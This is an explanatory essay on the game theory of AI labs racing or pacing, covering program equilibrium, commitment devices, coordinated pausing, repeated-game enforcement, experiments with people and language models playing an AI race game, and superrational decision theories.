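Two labs can agree that racing is dangerous and still race if each thinks it is the more careful one. Suppose A puts the risk at 60% if B races alone but only 40% if A does, because it trusts its own precautions. A then expects 0.6 × 0.9 × 100 = 54 from racing against a pacing rival, which is more than the 45 it expects if both pace. If B thinks the same about itself, both race, and each gets 15 if the risk with both racing is 70%. Advocates of racing often say that it would be worse if the other side got there first, and a lab that believes this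 about its rivals is likely to judge its own precautions generously. For both labs to pace, each therefore has to accept that its own racing is too dangerous, not just agree on the average risk.

The people who run the labs may also have different interests from the companies in the table. A reader who commented on *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* pointed out that building ASI quickly could decide whether an individual dies of old age or lives more or less forever. Such a person loses something by waiting even if nobody cheats. In the table with the higher risks, mutual pacing scores 45 and racing alone scores 36, so a leader would rather race if he saw more than a one-in-five chance that a slower ASI would come too late for him. The essay's author replied that government officials mostly don't think about life extension, but that the heads of AI labs very well might.

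## The view that promises written to depend on each other can hold

In the original table, a promise to pace fails because a lab can break it while its rival keeps pacing, and so earn 63 instead of 45. The third view is that labs can write their promises in a way that prevents this. Each lab commits in advance to a rule for choosing between pacing and racing that takes the other lab's rule into account. Game theorists have proved that such rules can sustain cooperation even in a game played only once. Their proofs assume that each side can read the other's rule, and that neither can change its rule once the other has read it.

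### The circle in "I will if you will"

If two labs each promise to do whatever the other does, they keep their word whether both slow down or both race. Some pairs of promises are worse because they cannot both be kept. *A commitment folk theorem* (Kalai, Kalai and colleagues, 2010) gives the example of two shops that each advertise a product at $500 and promise to undercut any competitor by $50. No pair of prices fits both adverts, since each price would have to be $50 below the other.

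Their solution is to make each promise depend on the other side's promise rather than its action. One of their examples is a divorce in which each spouse can hire a tough lawyer or a flexible one. Tough lawyers always fight. Flexible lawyers cooperate if the other side has also hired a flexible lawyer, and otherwise fight. A flexible lawyer only has to know whom the other spouse hired, not what that lawyer will do, so the promises aren't circular. If both spouses hire flexible lawyers, the lawyers cooperate, and neither spouse gains by switching to a tough lawyer because the other side's lawyer would then fight too.

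### Programs that read each other

Tennenholtz's *Program Equilibrium* (2004) works out the same idea for computer programs. Each player submits a program that will choose on its behalf, and each program can read the other's code before choosing. A program equilibrium is a set of programs from which no player can gain by submitting a different one. The two labs would each submit this program: "If the other program is identical to this one, pace. Otherwise, race."

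If both labs submit this program, each gets 45. If A submits anything else, B's program races, and A gets at most 30. A therefore loses at least 15 points by cheating, whereas with a bare promise it gained 18. A can no longer get 63, because it can't race without changing its program, and B's program would respond to the change by racing too.

These programs can help even labs that disagree about the danger. In the earlier case, both labs raced because B put the risk much lower than A did. With them, A expects 15 from submitting anything else and B expects 30, so both do better by pacing together, which gives each 45.

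This program's weakness is that the two texts must match exactly. Critch (2016) points out in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* that adding a comment to one copy ends the cooperation, even though the comment has no effect on how the program runs. Caspar Oesterheld, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, gives another example in the podcast interview *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium* (Filan, 2026). One programmer writes "if the programs are equal, cooperate, otherwise defect" and another writes "if they are different, defect, else cooperate". The two programs mean the same thing, but each would defect against the other. People can avoid this by agreeing on a text beforehand, but that is harder if they write their programs at different times or for more complicated tasks.

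### Pacing on proof

*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) replaced the comparison of texts with a search for a mathematical proof. Its program, FairBot, cooperates if it can prove that the other program will cooperate with it, and otherwise defects. It can therefore cooperate with programs whose code is very different from its own. As long as its logic is sound, it never cooperates with a program that defects against it.

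When two FairBots meet, each paces only if it can prove that the other will. Löb's theorem, which the logician Martin Löb published in 1955, offers a way out of this apparent circle. It applies to formal systems that include ordinary arithmetic. If such a system can prove, for some statement P, that "if P has a proof, then P is true", then it can also prove P. This isn't trivial, because such a system can't prove in general that whatever it proves is true.

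Applied to two labs that have both submitted FairBot, the argument runs as follows.

1. Let P be the statement "both programs pace".
2. Suppose P has a proof. Then A's program can prove that B's will pace, so it paces. For the same reason, B's program paces too.
3. So if P has a proof, P is true. This follows from the code of the two programs, so the system can prove it.
4. By Löb's theorem, the system can therefore prove P.
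5. Each program finds a proof that the other will pace, so both pace.

The result depends on what the programs try to prove. As Oesterheld explained to Filan, nothing in the logic marks cooperation as the good outcome. If each program instead raced when it could prove that the other would race, and otherwise slowed down, the same argument would show that both race.

No computer can search through every possible proof, so FairBot as defined here isn't quite a program. But Critch showed that the result still holds if each program checks only proofs up to a certain length, provided the limit is high enough. The two programs can have different limits. A harder problem is that people can prove very little about most complicated programs. Oesterheld and Filan both treat the proofs partly as a metaphor for well-founded beliefs about what the other side will do, and it isn't clear that Löb's theorem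 carries over to beliefs that fall short of proof.

FairBot also paces against a program that always paces, although it could get 63 by racing. Barasz and colleagues regard this as a flaw and designed a second program, PrudentBot, which paces only if it can prove both that the other program will pace against it and that the other program would race against one that always races. PrudentBot paces with itself and with FairBot but races against programs that always pace. On the labs' figures, a lab that always paces gets 7 against PrudentBot, while a lab that submits FairBot gets 45. A lab facing such a rival therefore does better with a conditional promise than with an unconditional one.

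### Pacing by imitation

A program could also avoid proofs by simulating the other program and copying what it does, but two such programs would simulate each other forever. *Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) solves this by having the program cooperate with a small probability e, without simulating the other program. Otherwise, it simulates the other program and copies its choice.

Suppose both labs submit this program with e at 10%. A's program has a 10% chance of pacing at once. Otherwise it simulates B's program, which follows the same rule and may simulate A's program in turn, and so on. The chain ends only when a program paces at once, which happens on average at the tenth program. Each earlier program copies the choice of the program it simulates, so A's real program always paces, and B's does too for the same reason.

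A lab that always races does worse than this if e is small enough. The other lab's program paces against it with probability e and otherwise copies it and races. The racer's expected payoff is therefore

63e + 30(1 − e) = 30 + 33e,

which is less than 45 when e is below about 0.45. At 10%, the racer gets 33.3 and would have done better to pace. At 50%, it gets 46.5, so racing pays. The imitating program also costs its owner something when the rival races, because it sometimes paces alone. At 10%, its owner gets 27.7 instead of the 30 it would have got by racing. A lower e reduces this cost but makes the chain of simulations longer.

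Labs wouldn't have to agree on a method for making their promises conditional. Oesterheld (2022) proves in *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* that the imitating program and FairBot cooperate with each other, and that both cooperate with PrudentBot if e is small enough. None of the three cooperates with the program that cooperates only with exact copies of itself.

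Imitation is harder with more than two labs. With three, each program has to simulate two others, each of which may simulate two more. When e is below one half, the simulations can multiply faster than they end. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) extends the method to larger groups. The extended method achieves the full range of cooperative outcomes if all the programs can draw on the same random numbers, and a smaller range if they can't.

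### The commitment folk theorem

These programs are one kind of commitment device. Kalai and colleagues prove that in any two-player game with a finite number of choices, a suitable set of such devices can sustain in equilibrium any feasible outcome, or mixture of outcomes, that gives each player at least as much as it could get if the other tried to minimize its payoff. In the labs' game that minimum is 30, because a lab can always get at least that by racing. Mutual pacing gives each lab 45, so such devices can sustain it.

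The theorem, which they call the commitment folk theorem, rests on several assumptions:

- Each device responds to the other player's device, not to the action that results, and gives a definite answer to every device the other player might choose.
- The devices can recognise each other, and they carry out their choices without their owners being able to overrule them.
- Both players know the game, including each other's payoffs.
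- Using a device is voluntary. A player can always decline and choose an action directly, and the other player's device can't react to that choice.

The last of these strengthens the result, because the players don't need anyone to force them into the arrangement. The assumption about payoffs is less realistic, since labs keep a lot secret from each other. *A folk theorem for Bayesian games with commitment* covers players who have private information, but only for outcomes in which no player could gain by misrepresenting what it knows. *Commitment games with conditional information revelation* adds devices that disclose private information only if certain conditions hold. A lab could use such a device to reveal how advanced its models are only to a rival that had agreed to do the same.

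The theorem also allows for lotteries, which are useful when the labs can't split something evenly, such as the right to release a new model first. The labs can run the draw without an outsider. Each submits a number between 0 and 1, and the devices add the two numbers and keep only the part after the decimal point. As long as one lab picks its number at random, the other can't bias the result.

### What a company could use instead of code

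Barasz and colleagues say that governments and corporations may be more like the programs in their paper than individual people are, but that applying the theorems to these institutions would not be straightforward. Oesterheld is somewhat more willing to draw the comparison, and in the interview he likens laws and constitutions to an institution's source code. He gives a policy of never negotiating with terrorists as an example of a rule that others can know in advance. For a company's rule to function like a program, rivals must be able to read it, it must determine what the company does, and the company must be unable to change it after rivals have relied on it.

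A published safety procedure is easy to read, but the lab that wrote it can usually rewrite it, as Anthropic did with its earlier pledge to pause. A corporate charter is harder to amend, though it is normally too general for a rival to learn from it whether a particular training run will go ahead. A secret board resolution might bind a lab's managers, but a rival that doesn't know about it has no reason to respond.

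A contract comes closer to Tennenholtz's program. Kalai and colleagues describe a buyer and a seller in an estate agent's office full of contracts. Each can sign any of them, but the sale goes through only if both sign identical texts. This requirement is less of a problem for contracts, because lawyers can agree on the wording before anyone signs. But a contract doesn't control a company the way code controls a computer. If one lab breaks the contract, the others have to find out and then go to court.

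A lab could let software make some of its decisions. Oesterheld's example is a charity that publishes the code of the AI system it uses to allocate donations. In principle a lab could do the same with the system that schedules its training runs. Rivals would still have to check that the lab used the published code to schedule its runs and had no other computers to train on. An outside auditor could do some of this checking and also report on internal rules that the lab doesn't want competitors to read.

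### Coordinated pausing

The nearest practical design is probably the one that Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett set out in *Coordinated Pausing*. It has five steps:

1. The labs or an outside body test frontier models for dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to find software vulnerabilities or develop biological weapons.
2. If a model fails, its developer stops training and deploying it. The developer also pauses work on similar models, restricts access to any it has already released and doesn't publish related research.
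3. The other labs learn of the failure and pause work on similar models too.
4. The developer isolates the model, investigates why it failed and adds safeguards, preferably with a third party overseeing the work.
5. The labs resume once they meet a safety threshold, which may be stricter than the one that triggered the pause.

The four versions of the scheme differ mainly in who carries out these steps.

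| Version | Who runs the tests | How other labs find out | Who enforces the pause | Who decides when work resumes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | Labs or a third party | From published results | Nobody, though the public and whistleblowers can apply pressure | Each lab for itself |
| Pausing agreement | An auditor | From the lab whose model failed | The other labs, through contractual penalties | The labs together |
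| Shared auditor | The auditor | From the auditor | The auditor | The auditor |
| Legal requirement | An auditor | From a regulator | The regulator | The regulator |

Voluntary pausing is the easiest to arrange, but the labs would have little more than each other's promises to rely on. Alaga and Schuett think the law should eventually require pausing, but they find the shared auditor particularly promising as a compromise between what would work and what labs might accept. Each lab would sign its own agreement with the auditor, which might also avoid some of the antitrust problems of a pact between competitors.

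The shared auditor also stops the labs' promises from depending on each other in a circle. A lab has to pause when the auditor tells it that a model has failed, so it doesn't have to predict what its rivals will do. Joining is still conditional, because no lab will want to sign alone, but the labs could add a clause saying that no agreement takes effect until all the named labs have signed.

But the scheme differs somewhat from what Anthropic proposed in June. It starts only when a model fails a test, whereas Favaro and Clark were writing about a slowdown that labs might want before then. A similar contract could limit the pace of development and have the auditor report any lab that exceeded the limit, though pace may be harder to define than failure on an agreed test.

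A lab may also break the contract and pay the penalty. Alaga and Schuett note that courts often can't make a company keep its promise, only pay damages. In the two-lab example, a fine of 10 points would still leave a lab 8 points better off if it raced while its rival paused. They suggest large penalties tied to revenue, which would also help if the value of winning grew over time. Another suggestion is that cloud computing companies write the pause into their terms of service and cut off labs that ignore it, though this would do little to stop a lab with its own data centres.

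Labs could also misuse the scheme. A leading lab might dishonestly trigger a pause to hold back its competitors, while a lab that was behind might want one to catch up. Alaga and Schuett would make the tests transparent and protect whistleblowers, since faking a failed test would probably involve several teams. Having one auditor run all the tests should make manipulation even harder, but it gives that auditor a great deal of power, and a mistaken decision could cost the labs billions of dollars.

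A pause also might not stop progress, because labs could spend it improving their algorithms on smaller models and then make a sudden leap when they regain full use of their computers. Alaga and Schuett propose restricting research that advances capabilities during the pause, but they concede that some safety techniques improve capabilities too. An auditor would therefore have to judge what the labs were working on, as well as whether their large training runs had stopped.

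### When leaders can rewrite the rules

In a program game, nobody can edit a program after the other program has read it. A company's leaders can usually find a way to change its rules, which may be the most serious objection to treating those rules as code. How much this matters depends on how much warning B gets. If A has to announce any change in advance, and B can start racing as soon as A does, A gets 30 by abandoning the agreement instead of 45 by keeping it, so being able to rewrite its rules doesn't help it. If A can change them secretly or overnight, it may get close to 63 before B responds.

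Labs could make their promises more credible without making them permanent. A contract could require a lab to give long notice before withdrawing, or require the other labs' consent to any amendment. An auditor could report any departure from the published rules. These measures work only if the other labs learn of a breach soon enough to respond. They are also less effective in the last stages of a race, when even a short head start might be decisive.

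### Unequal terms and the rush to commit

The folk theorem shows that labs can reach mutual pacing, but not that they will. If neither lab uses a commitment device, both racing is still an equilibrium. Many agreements that favour one side can also be equilibria. Suppose B always paces, while A paces with a probability of 70% and otherwise races. A gets 50.4 and B gets 33.6. Both payoffs are still above 30, so programs that punish any departure from these terms can make them an equilibrium.

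The labs would have to choose among these agreements, and FairBot and PrudentBot include no method for choosing. Barasz and colleagues list this as an open problem and expect it to be harder with three or more players, who might have to agree on how to divide a prize. Kalai and colleagues are more hopeful about contracts. They think people who can talk beforehand are fairly likely to settle on the same one, as buyers and sellers do every day. Talk is more useful here than for bare promises because neither lab gains by breaking the agreement once both have signed. The labs may still disagree about which contract to sign, especially if one is ahead and wants to keep its lead.

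Commitment devices can also make that disagreement worse. Suppose A commits first, and irrevocably, to race unless B accepts the unequal terms. B then gets 33.6 if it accepts and 30 if it races, so it accepts. But B would like to do the same to A. If both commit to such demands before seeing the other's, neither demand is met, both labs race and each gets 30. In a commitment race, each side hurries to bind itself before the other can, which rewards labs for committing before they have thought through the consequences.

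A player who moves first can invite cooperation instead of making a harsh demand. Oesterheld points out in the interview that the first player can submit a program that runs the other player's program and copies what it does. The second player then does best by cooperating. On the labs' figures, each would get 45. The first lab could demand terms that give it 50.4, but it would get 30 if the second lab refused. The demand is better than a certain 45 only if the chance that the second lab gives in is above about 74%.

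B can lower that chance by announcing beforehand that it will race against any lab that demands unequal terms. This works only if A believes it, and A has reason for doubt, because once A has made its demand, B loses 3.6 points by refusing. A may have trouble making its own threat credible for much the same reason. If B refuses and offers equal terms instead, A gets 45 by accepting and only 30 by racing, so it has good reason to drop its demand unless it has made itself unable to. An auditor or a contract that makes a lab's promise to slow down more believable could do the same for its ultimatums. A contract that takes effect only when every party signs is safer in this respect, because it binds nobody to race if the negotiations fail.

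## The view that repeated dealings make promises worth keeping

The fourth view is that labs can hold each other to their promises without the threat of court damages that backs a contract, as long as they expect to keep dealing with each other. A lab that breaks a promise this year will want its rivals to hold back again next year, and they can refuse. Even a selfish lab will keep its promise if its rivals' future restraint is worth more to it than the gain from one breach.

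### When the future outweighs a breach

The original payoff table can describe repeated dealings if its figures are what each lab earns in one period, say a month, and the labs face the same choice again in the next. Each lab paces as long as both have always paced, and races forever once either has raced. Game theorists call this rule a grim trigger.

Labs care less about later periods than about the present one, partly because the race may be over by then. Let δ be the weight a lab puts on the next period's payoff, δ² the weight on the payoff in the period after that, and so on. If the race has a 10% chance of ending before the next period, and the lab has no other reason to discount the future, δ is 0.9.

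A lab that keeps pacing earns 45 in every period, which is worth 45/(1 − δ) in total. A lab that breaks its promise earns 63 once and 30 in every later period, which is worth 63 + 30δ/(1 − δ). Multiplying both totals by 1 − δ shows that pacing is at least as good when

45 ≥ 63(1 − δ) + 30δ.

This simplifies to δ ≥ 18/33, or about 0.55. A lab that breaks its promise gains 18 points now but loses 15 in every later period, so breaking the promise is worthwhile only if the lab doubts that there will be many more periods.

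That isn't a demanding condition, and it becomes easier to meet if a catastrophe ends the competition for good instead of wiping out one period's earnings, because racing then also shortens the time in which a lab can earn anything. With the same figures, the weight needed (leaving aside the risk of catastrophe itself) falls to about 0.45.

### Slow detection and a race near its end

In the example so far, B learns of A's breach at once and responds in the next period. If the detection lag is L periods, A earns 63 in each of L periods before B starts to race, and the condition becomes δ^L ≥ 18/33.

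| Periods before the rival responds | Weight needed on the next period | Highest chance of the race ending in any one period |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.55 | 45% |
| 3 | 0.82 | 18% |
| 6 | 0.90 | 10% |
| 12 | 0.95 | 5% |

The last column assumes that labs discount the future only because the race may end. In that case δ^L is the chance that the race will still be going when the punishment begins, and a lab keeps its promise only if it puts that chance at 55% or more. If the lag is six months, the lab has to expect the race to last about ten more months.

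A pact can therefore hold for years and then fail, even though nobody's payoffs or intentions have changed. Cheating still takes six months to detect, but the time left shrinks until a lab that cheats can expect to finish before anyone catches it. The sceptics' last-round problem is the extreme case, in which no punishment can follow.

The table also makes the promise look easier to keep than it is, because it assumes the labs start level again after a breach. A lab that has raced in secret for months begins the open race with a lead. If that lead raises its later payoff from 30 to 40, the weight needed with a three-period lag rises from 0.82 to 0.92. If it raises the payoff to 45 or more, no weight is enough, because the punishment no longer leaves the lab worse off than pacing would. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), which examines a proposed pause between the United States and China, reaches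 a similar conclusion about equally capable countries. Their agreement holds only if the lead a country would need for a decisive advantage is long enough.

### Tit-for-tat and small matched steps

Under a grim trigger, one false alarm ends the pact permanently, and each lab loses 15 points in every later period. The threat may also not be believable. After a breach, both labs would gain by restarting the pact, and a lab that expects its rival to agree to restart has less reason not to cheat.

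Under tit-for-tat, which is milder than a grim trigger, a lab begins by pacing and then copies its rival's move from the previous period. If A races once and then goes back to pacing, it gets 63 and then 7, instead of 45 twice. Racing forever earns A the same as it would against a grim trigger, so tit-for-tat requires the same weight on the future, 0.55.

Mistakes are a problem here too. If A wrongly concludes that B raced last month, A races this month, B copies it next month, and they keep taking turns racing. Each then averages 35 per period instead of 45. A lab can break the cycle by overlooking some apparent breaches at random. When δ is 0.9 and B responds in the next period, B can overlook nearly 40% of them before A would do better by racing all the time.

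Labs can also slow down in small matched steps. A slows by a tenth of the intended amount and waits for B to do the same before going further. If gains and losses shrink in proportion, A risks 2.3 points per period by going first instead of 23. If B cheats at this step, it gains 1.8 points and gives up the larger benefits of the later steps. Schelling recommended much the same in *The Strategy of Conflict*, because small steps let each side test the other's good faith at little risk. It is better not to fix the number of steps in advance, since a lab that knows which step is the last has no reason to match it.

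Checking more often also helps. A lab that sees a 60% chance of the race ending within a year gives next year's payoffs a weight of 0.4, which is too low to sustain a promise if the labs check on each other once a year. The weight from one month to the next is about 0.93, which is high enough if the others discover a breach within seven months.

The matching offers that Anthropic and OpenAI made about embedded evaluators resemble a small step of this kind. But some of a lab's decisions can't be divided into small steps. A lab can give up a tenth of its computing power for a month, but it either starts a particular training run or doesn't, and one run could produce the model that decides the race.

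### Two firms that share a disaster

The labs' table has no lasting leads and treats every period alike. Fudenberg and Koh drop both simplifications in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, the September 2026 paper behind the cutoffs for disaster risk given earlier. Their two firms can change speed at any moment, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (racing). A firm's profit at each moment is

e^(α × own capability − β × rival's capability),

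and it discounts future profits at a rate r. As before, safety research advances at speed g, and a disaster can happen only while the leading firm is ahead of it.

Most of the paper uses a demanding kind of equilibrium called Markov-perfect. Each firm bases its speed only on the present state, which consists of the two firms' capabilities and the progress of safety research. Its strategy must be a best reply from every possible state. Firms therefore respond to a rival's current position but don't punish the rival for how it got there. Pacing can still be an equilibrium, because a firm that pushes ahead of safety research puts its own future profits at risk.

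Fudenberg and Koh then let the firms' choices depend on past behavior. Both firms keep pace with safety research, and if either departs from this, both race forever. As long as the danger isn't so great that a firm would refuse to carry out that threat, the arrangement works whenever both firms prefer permanent pacing to permanent racing. There is no separate minimum for patience, because the rival sees a breach and responds at once, leaving the firm that commits it no head start. Similarly, when the detection lag in the labs' table shrinks to zero, the only requirement is that 45 be more than 30.

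In practice, labs have models that outsiders haven't seen. Fudenberg and Koh represent this with a lag L between when a firm develops a capability and when it deploys it. They use ordinary Nash equilibrium for this part. A capability becomes visible to the rival, earns profits and adds to the risk only once it is deployed. A firm that secretly races gains a lead of (1 − g)L before its rival finds out, and it keeps that lead because both firms race at the same speed from then on.

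How much the lag before retaliation matters depends on the risk. If the risk is so low that the firms prefer mutual racing to mutual pacing, they can't sustain pacing, however short the lag. In a middle range, they can sustain it only up to a certain lag. If the risk is high enough, they can sustain it at any lag, because a firm would be unwise to race even if its rival never retaliated.

With α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, as in the earlier example, and a discount rate of 3, which the paper uses in its illustrations, the formulas give these limits for a constant disaster rate:

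| Disaster rate when ahead of safety research | Longest lag at which pacing survives |
|---|---|
| 0.5 or less | none |
| 0.6 | 0.09 |
| 0.75 | 0.27 |
| 0.9 | 0.61 |
| 1 or more | any |

One unit of time here is how long a racing firm takes to multiply its profits by about seven while its rival stands still. If that takes a year, the three limits in the middle are about one, three and seven months. These figures aren't literal estimates, because a discount rate of 3 a year makes the firms extremely impatient. Lowering the rate to 2 raises the three-month limit to five months. But a lab might keep a new model to itself for roughly a few months, so the lag could plausibly determine whether a pact holds.

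Fudenberg and Koh suggest that an embedded evaluator could shorten the lag by reporting on a lab's models before release, which assumes that the evaluator would notice a breach. Their model also assumes that an unreleased system earns nothing and poses no danger. In practice, a lab can use such a system to speed up its own research, which makes a hidden breach more tempting than in the model, but it can also lose control of the system before releasing it, which makes a breach less tempting.

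The firms may still fail to cooperate. Mutual racing is a Nash equilibrium at every lag, and one firm usually can't end the race by slowing down first. In one of the paper's cases, a firm with a small lead slows down until its rival catches up, but the rival never stops racing. The leader ends up about 1.5% worse off than if it had raced from the start.

Setting an example works better if rivals notice it quickly. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh study firms that can't restart once they stop. When conditions don't change over time, a firm that learns its rival has stopped does best to stop too. If the firms' monitoring of each other is at or below a certain speed, racing forever is an equilibrium, and disaster is then certain. Faster monitoring rules out this equilibrium.

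### How people played an AI race

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han tested how people behave in a repeated race. They analysed the choices of 338 participants recruited online. Each participant played as a company racing one anonymous opponent. In every round, both players chose between safe and unsafe development without seeing the other's choice. Safe development moved a company forward by 1.0 and unsafe development by 1.5. A race lasted at least five rounds, and from the fifth onwards each round had a 20% chance of being the last.

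The company that was ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2. If the two were level, they split the prize. Players also earned points in each round, 1 each if both were safe and 2 each if both were unsafe. If only one was unsafe, that player earned 2.4 points and the safe player earned 0.6.

Each unsafe choice raised a player's risk of losing everything earned in the race. The final risk was the share of rounds the player had spent on unsafe work, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. It applied only to players who won or tied.

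Two players who were always safe could expect 59 points each, while two who were always unsafe could expect about 61 at the lowest maximum risk, 27 at the middle one and 7 at the highest. Players in the two riskier groups therefore had good reason to want mutual safety, but they had an easy way to cheat. In a nine-round race against an opponent who was always safe, a single unsafe round won the whole prize instead of half, and with a maximum risk of 60% it brought only about a 7% chance of losing everything.

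From the second round on, players chose unsafe development 64% of the time at the lowest maximum risk and 56% of the time at each of the two higher levels. Domingos and Han had predicted that people would be more careful when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%. They had also expected attitudes to risk, which they measured beforehand with a choice of gambles, to affect play. The data supported neither prediction.

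The opponent's previous move seemed to matter more. In one of the main analyses, the odds of an unsafe choice were about 2.3 times as high after an unsafe move by the opponent as after a safe one. This looks like tit-for-tat, which researchers have also found in repeated prisoner's dilemmas. The pattern gives some support to the view that labs would reward restraint, but it also means that one unsafe move can set off another.

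The evidence for the claim in the paper's title is weaker. Players who were behind tended to take more risks, but this result was statistically significant in one version of the full analysis (p = 0.048) and not in another (p = 0.11). Domingos and Han hadn't planned these analyses. In the kind of model they had planned, even the effect of the opponent's last move fell just short of significance (p = 0.057).

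The players couldn't talk or make promises, so the experiment doesn't show whether people keep them. Losing was also safe, whereas an AI catastrophe would hurt the losers too. The participants were strangers playing for a few pounds in a session of about twenty minutes, while a chief executive answers to a board and investors, has months to think, and will meet the same rivals again. At most, the study suggests that a rival's last move may influence such a person more than the risk itself does.

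### How language models played it

In August 2026, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, gave the same game to seven language models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. These are the shares of unsafe choices in the first five rounds:

| Player | Unsafe choices |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% |
| People | 56% |
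| Three Gemini models | 73% to 83% |

GPT-5.4-nano's average came closest to the human figure, but the opponent's last move, which was the best predictor of what people would do next, helped very little in predicting the model's next choice. Claude Sonnet 5 was much more like people in this respect, though it made far fewer unsafe choices. The researchers also ran races with three to five players using the two OpenAI models, and unsafe play didn't rise steadily with the number of players.

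Some of these choices may not have been strategic. Pham and colleagues tested whether a model could follow the game, but only with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model that was not one of the seven. It recalled the rules 97% of the time but worked out how a move changed the state of the race only 22% of the time, and the expected payoff 17% of the time. The larger models may well do better, but the study didn't test them on this.

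The wording of the prompt also strongly affected the models' choices. When the researchers described a company's executive as highly tolerant of risk instead of highly averse to it, the share of unsafe choices rose by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. Among people, measured attitudes to risk made almost no difference. Because one description in a prompt can change a model's choices this much, those choices are a poor guide to what the head of a real lab would do. Pham and colleagues limit their findings to the models and prompts they tested, and note that the game leaves out communication, regulation and uncertainty about what rivals can do.

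## The view that leaders who reason alike can trust each other

The fifth view is that two labs could both slow down even if they faced the choice only once, signed nothing and had no way to punish each other. If the leaders of labs A and B reason about the problem in the same way, A's leader should expect B's to reach the same conclusion. The usual argument for racing instead assumes that B's choice is fixed while A decides.

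### Superrationality

The cognitive scientist Hofstadter (1985) compared reasoning about the prisoner's dilemma to arithmetic. Two schoolchildren who correctly divide 507 by 13 will both get 39, although neither influences the other. Similarly, if reasoning alone settles what to do in a prisoner's dilemma, all players who reason correctly will reach the same answer. Either they all cooperate or they all defect, and each of them does better if they all cooperate. For labs A and B, the only possible outcomes are then 45 each and 30 each. Neither can get 63, because that requires the two leaders to reach different answers.

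Hofstadter called players of this kind superrational. Each must be rational, count on the others to be rational, count on them to count on everyone else, and so on. The players don't communicate. Similarly, a pupil who corrects her answer from 49 to 39 now expects the other pupils to have written 39, but her correction doesn't change what they wrote.

Hofstadter tried the idea on twenty friends by post. Each chose once whether to cooperate or defect, and that choice applied against all nineteen others. In each pairing, two cooperators earned $3 each, two defectors earned $1 each, and a defector paired with a cooperator earned $5 while the cooperator got nothing. Each friend would have received $57 if all had cooperated and $19 if all had defected. Fourteen defected and received $43 each, and the six cooperators received $15 each. One of the defectors was Robert Axelrod, whose research had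 shown how well cooperation does in repeated games. Even some of the cooperators hadn't followed Hofstadter's argument. One tossed a coin, and another didn't want an international journal to record him as a defector.

Hofstadter thought his letter should have stressed that all the players were rational. But he also came to wonder whether his argument resembled the sentence "This sentence is true", which a reader can consistently take to be either true or false. The argument works if all the players accept it and fails if they all reject it.

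The argument is also simplest when everyone is in the same position, but real labs differ in their positions. Fourny (2017) extends superrational reasoning to games with unequal payoffs, provided no player is indifferent between any two outcomes. However, the equilibrium he defines doesn't always exist.

### Newcomb's problem

Philosophers have debated the same reasoning using Newcomb's problem, a puzzle Robert Nozick published in 1969. A player sees a transparent box containing $1,000 and an opaque one containing either $1,000,000 or nothing. She can take both boxes or only the opaque one. Beforehand, a predictor who is right 99% of the time put the million in the opaque box if he expected her to take only that box, and otherwise left it empty.

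People who take only the opaque box get $990,000 on average, and people who take both get $11,000. But the predictor has already filled the opaque box or left it empty, and either way, taking both boxes yields $1,000 more than taking only the opaque one.

In *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem*, Lewis (1979) argued that the two puzzles are the same. He imagined two prisoners who can each take $1,000 or decline it, and who each receive a million only if the other declines. This is a prisoner's dilemma because taking the thousand always leaves a prisoner $1,000 better off, yet each gets a million if both decline and only a thousand if both take it. It is also a Newcomb problem if one prisoner's choice is a good guide to the other's. The predictor in Newcomb's problem could work by building a replica of the player and watching what it does, and another person in the same predicament is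 a replica of sorts.

The other prisoner needn't be a very good replica. With these sums, a prisoner expects more money from declining the thousand than from taking it if he thinks the other is more than 50.05% likely to match him, averaged over the two choices. Lewis would still take the thousand, even if he were certain that his partner would choose as he did, because his choice doesn't affect his partner's and taking it gains him $1,000 either way.

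Leslie (1991) thought this missed the force of Lewis's own comparison. If someone really is my double, by throwing a stone I make certain that he throws one too. Leslie called this "quasi-causing" and considered it as good as causing for getting things done. This reply is strong for exact doubles but much weaker for two people who merely have similar views.

### Three ways to compare pacing and racing

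The dispute is between rival theories of rational choice. In causal decision theory, a person judges an action by what it would cause. In evidential decision theory, she judges it by what she should expect to happen given that she takes it, whether or not the action causes it.

Suppose A thinks B will match A's choice with probability r, whether A paces or races. On the evidential view, pacing is worth 45r + 7(1 − r) to A, and racing is worth 30r + 63(1 − r). Pacing is at least as good when 71r ≥ 56, which means r is at least 56/71, or about 0.79.

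| Chance that B matches A | Expected payoff if A paces | Expected payoff if A races |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 26.0 | 46.5 |
| 70% | 33.6 | 39.9 |
| 79% | 37.0 | 37.0 |
| 90% | 41.2 | 33.3 |
| 100% | 45.0 | 30.0 |

A causal reasoner would race in every row. Her choice can't change the probability that B paces, so she uses the same probability for both options, and racing then earns 18 to 23 points more than pacing.

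The labs need much more similarity than Lewis's prisoners because their temptation to defect is larger relative to what depends on the other's choice. Each prisoner gains $1,000 by defecting, while $1 million depends on what the other does. Each lab gains about 20 points by racing, while its rival's choice is worth about 35. Two labs that each tossed a coin would match half the time, so a 79% chance of matching is more demanding than it may look. In the riskier table, where the labs are in an assurance game, the threshold falls to about 52%.

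Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) propose a third approach in *Functional Decision Theory*. A functional decision theorist treats her decision as the output of a procedure and asks which output would have the best results, taking into account everyone else who is running or predicting that procedure. If two leaders use exactly the same procedure, they will make the same choice. Both pace, because each then gets 45 instead of 30.

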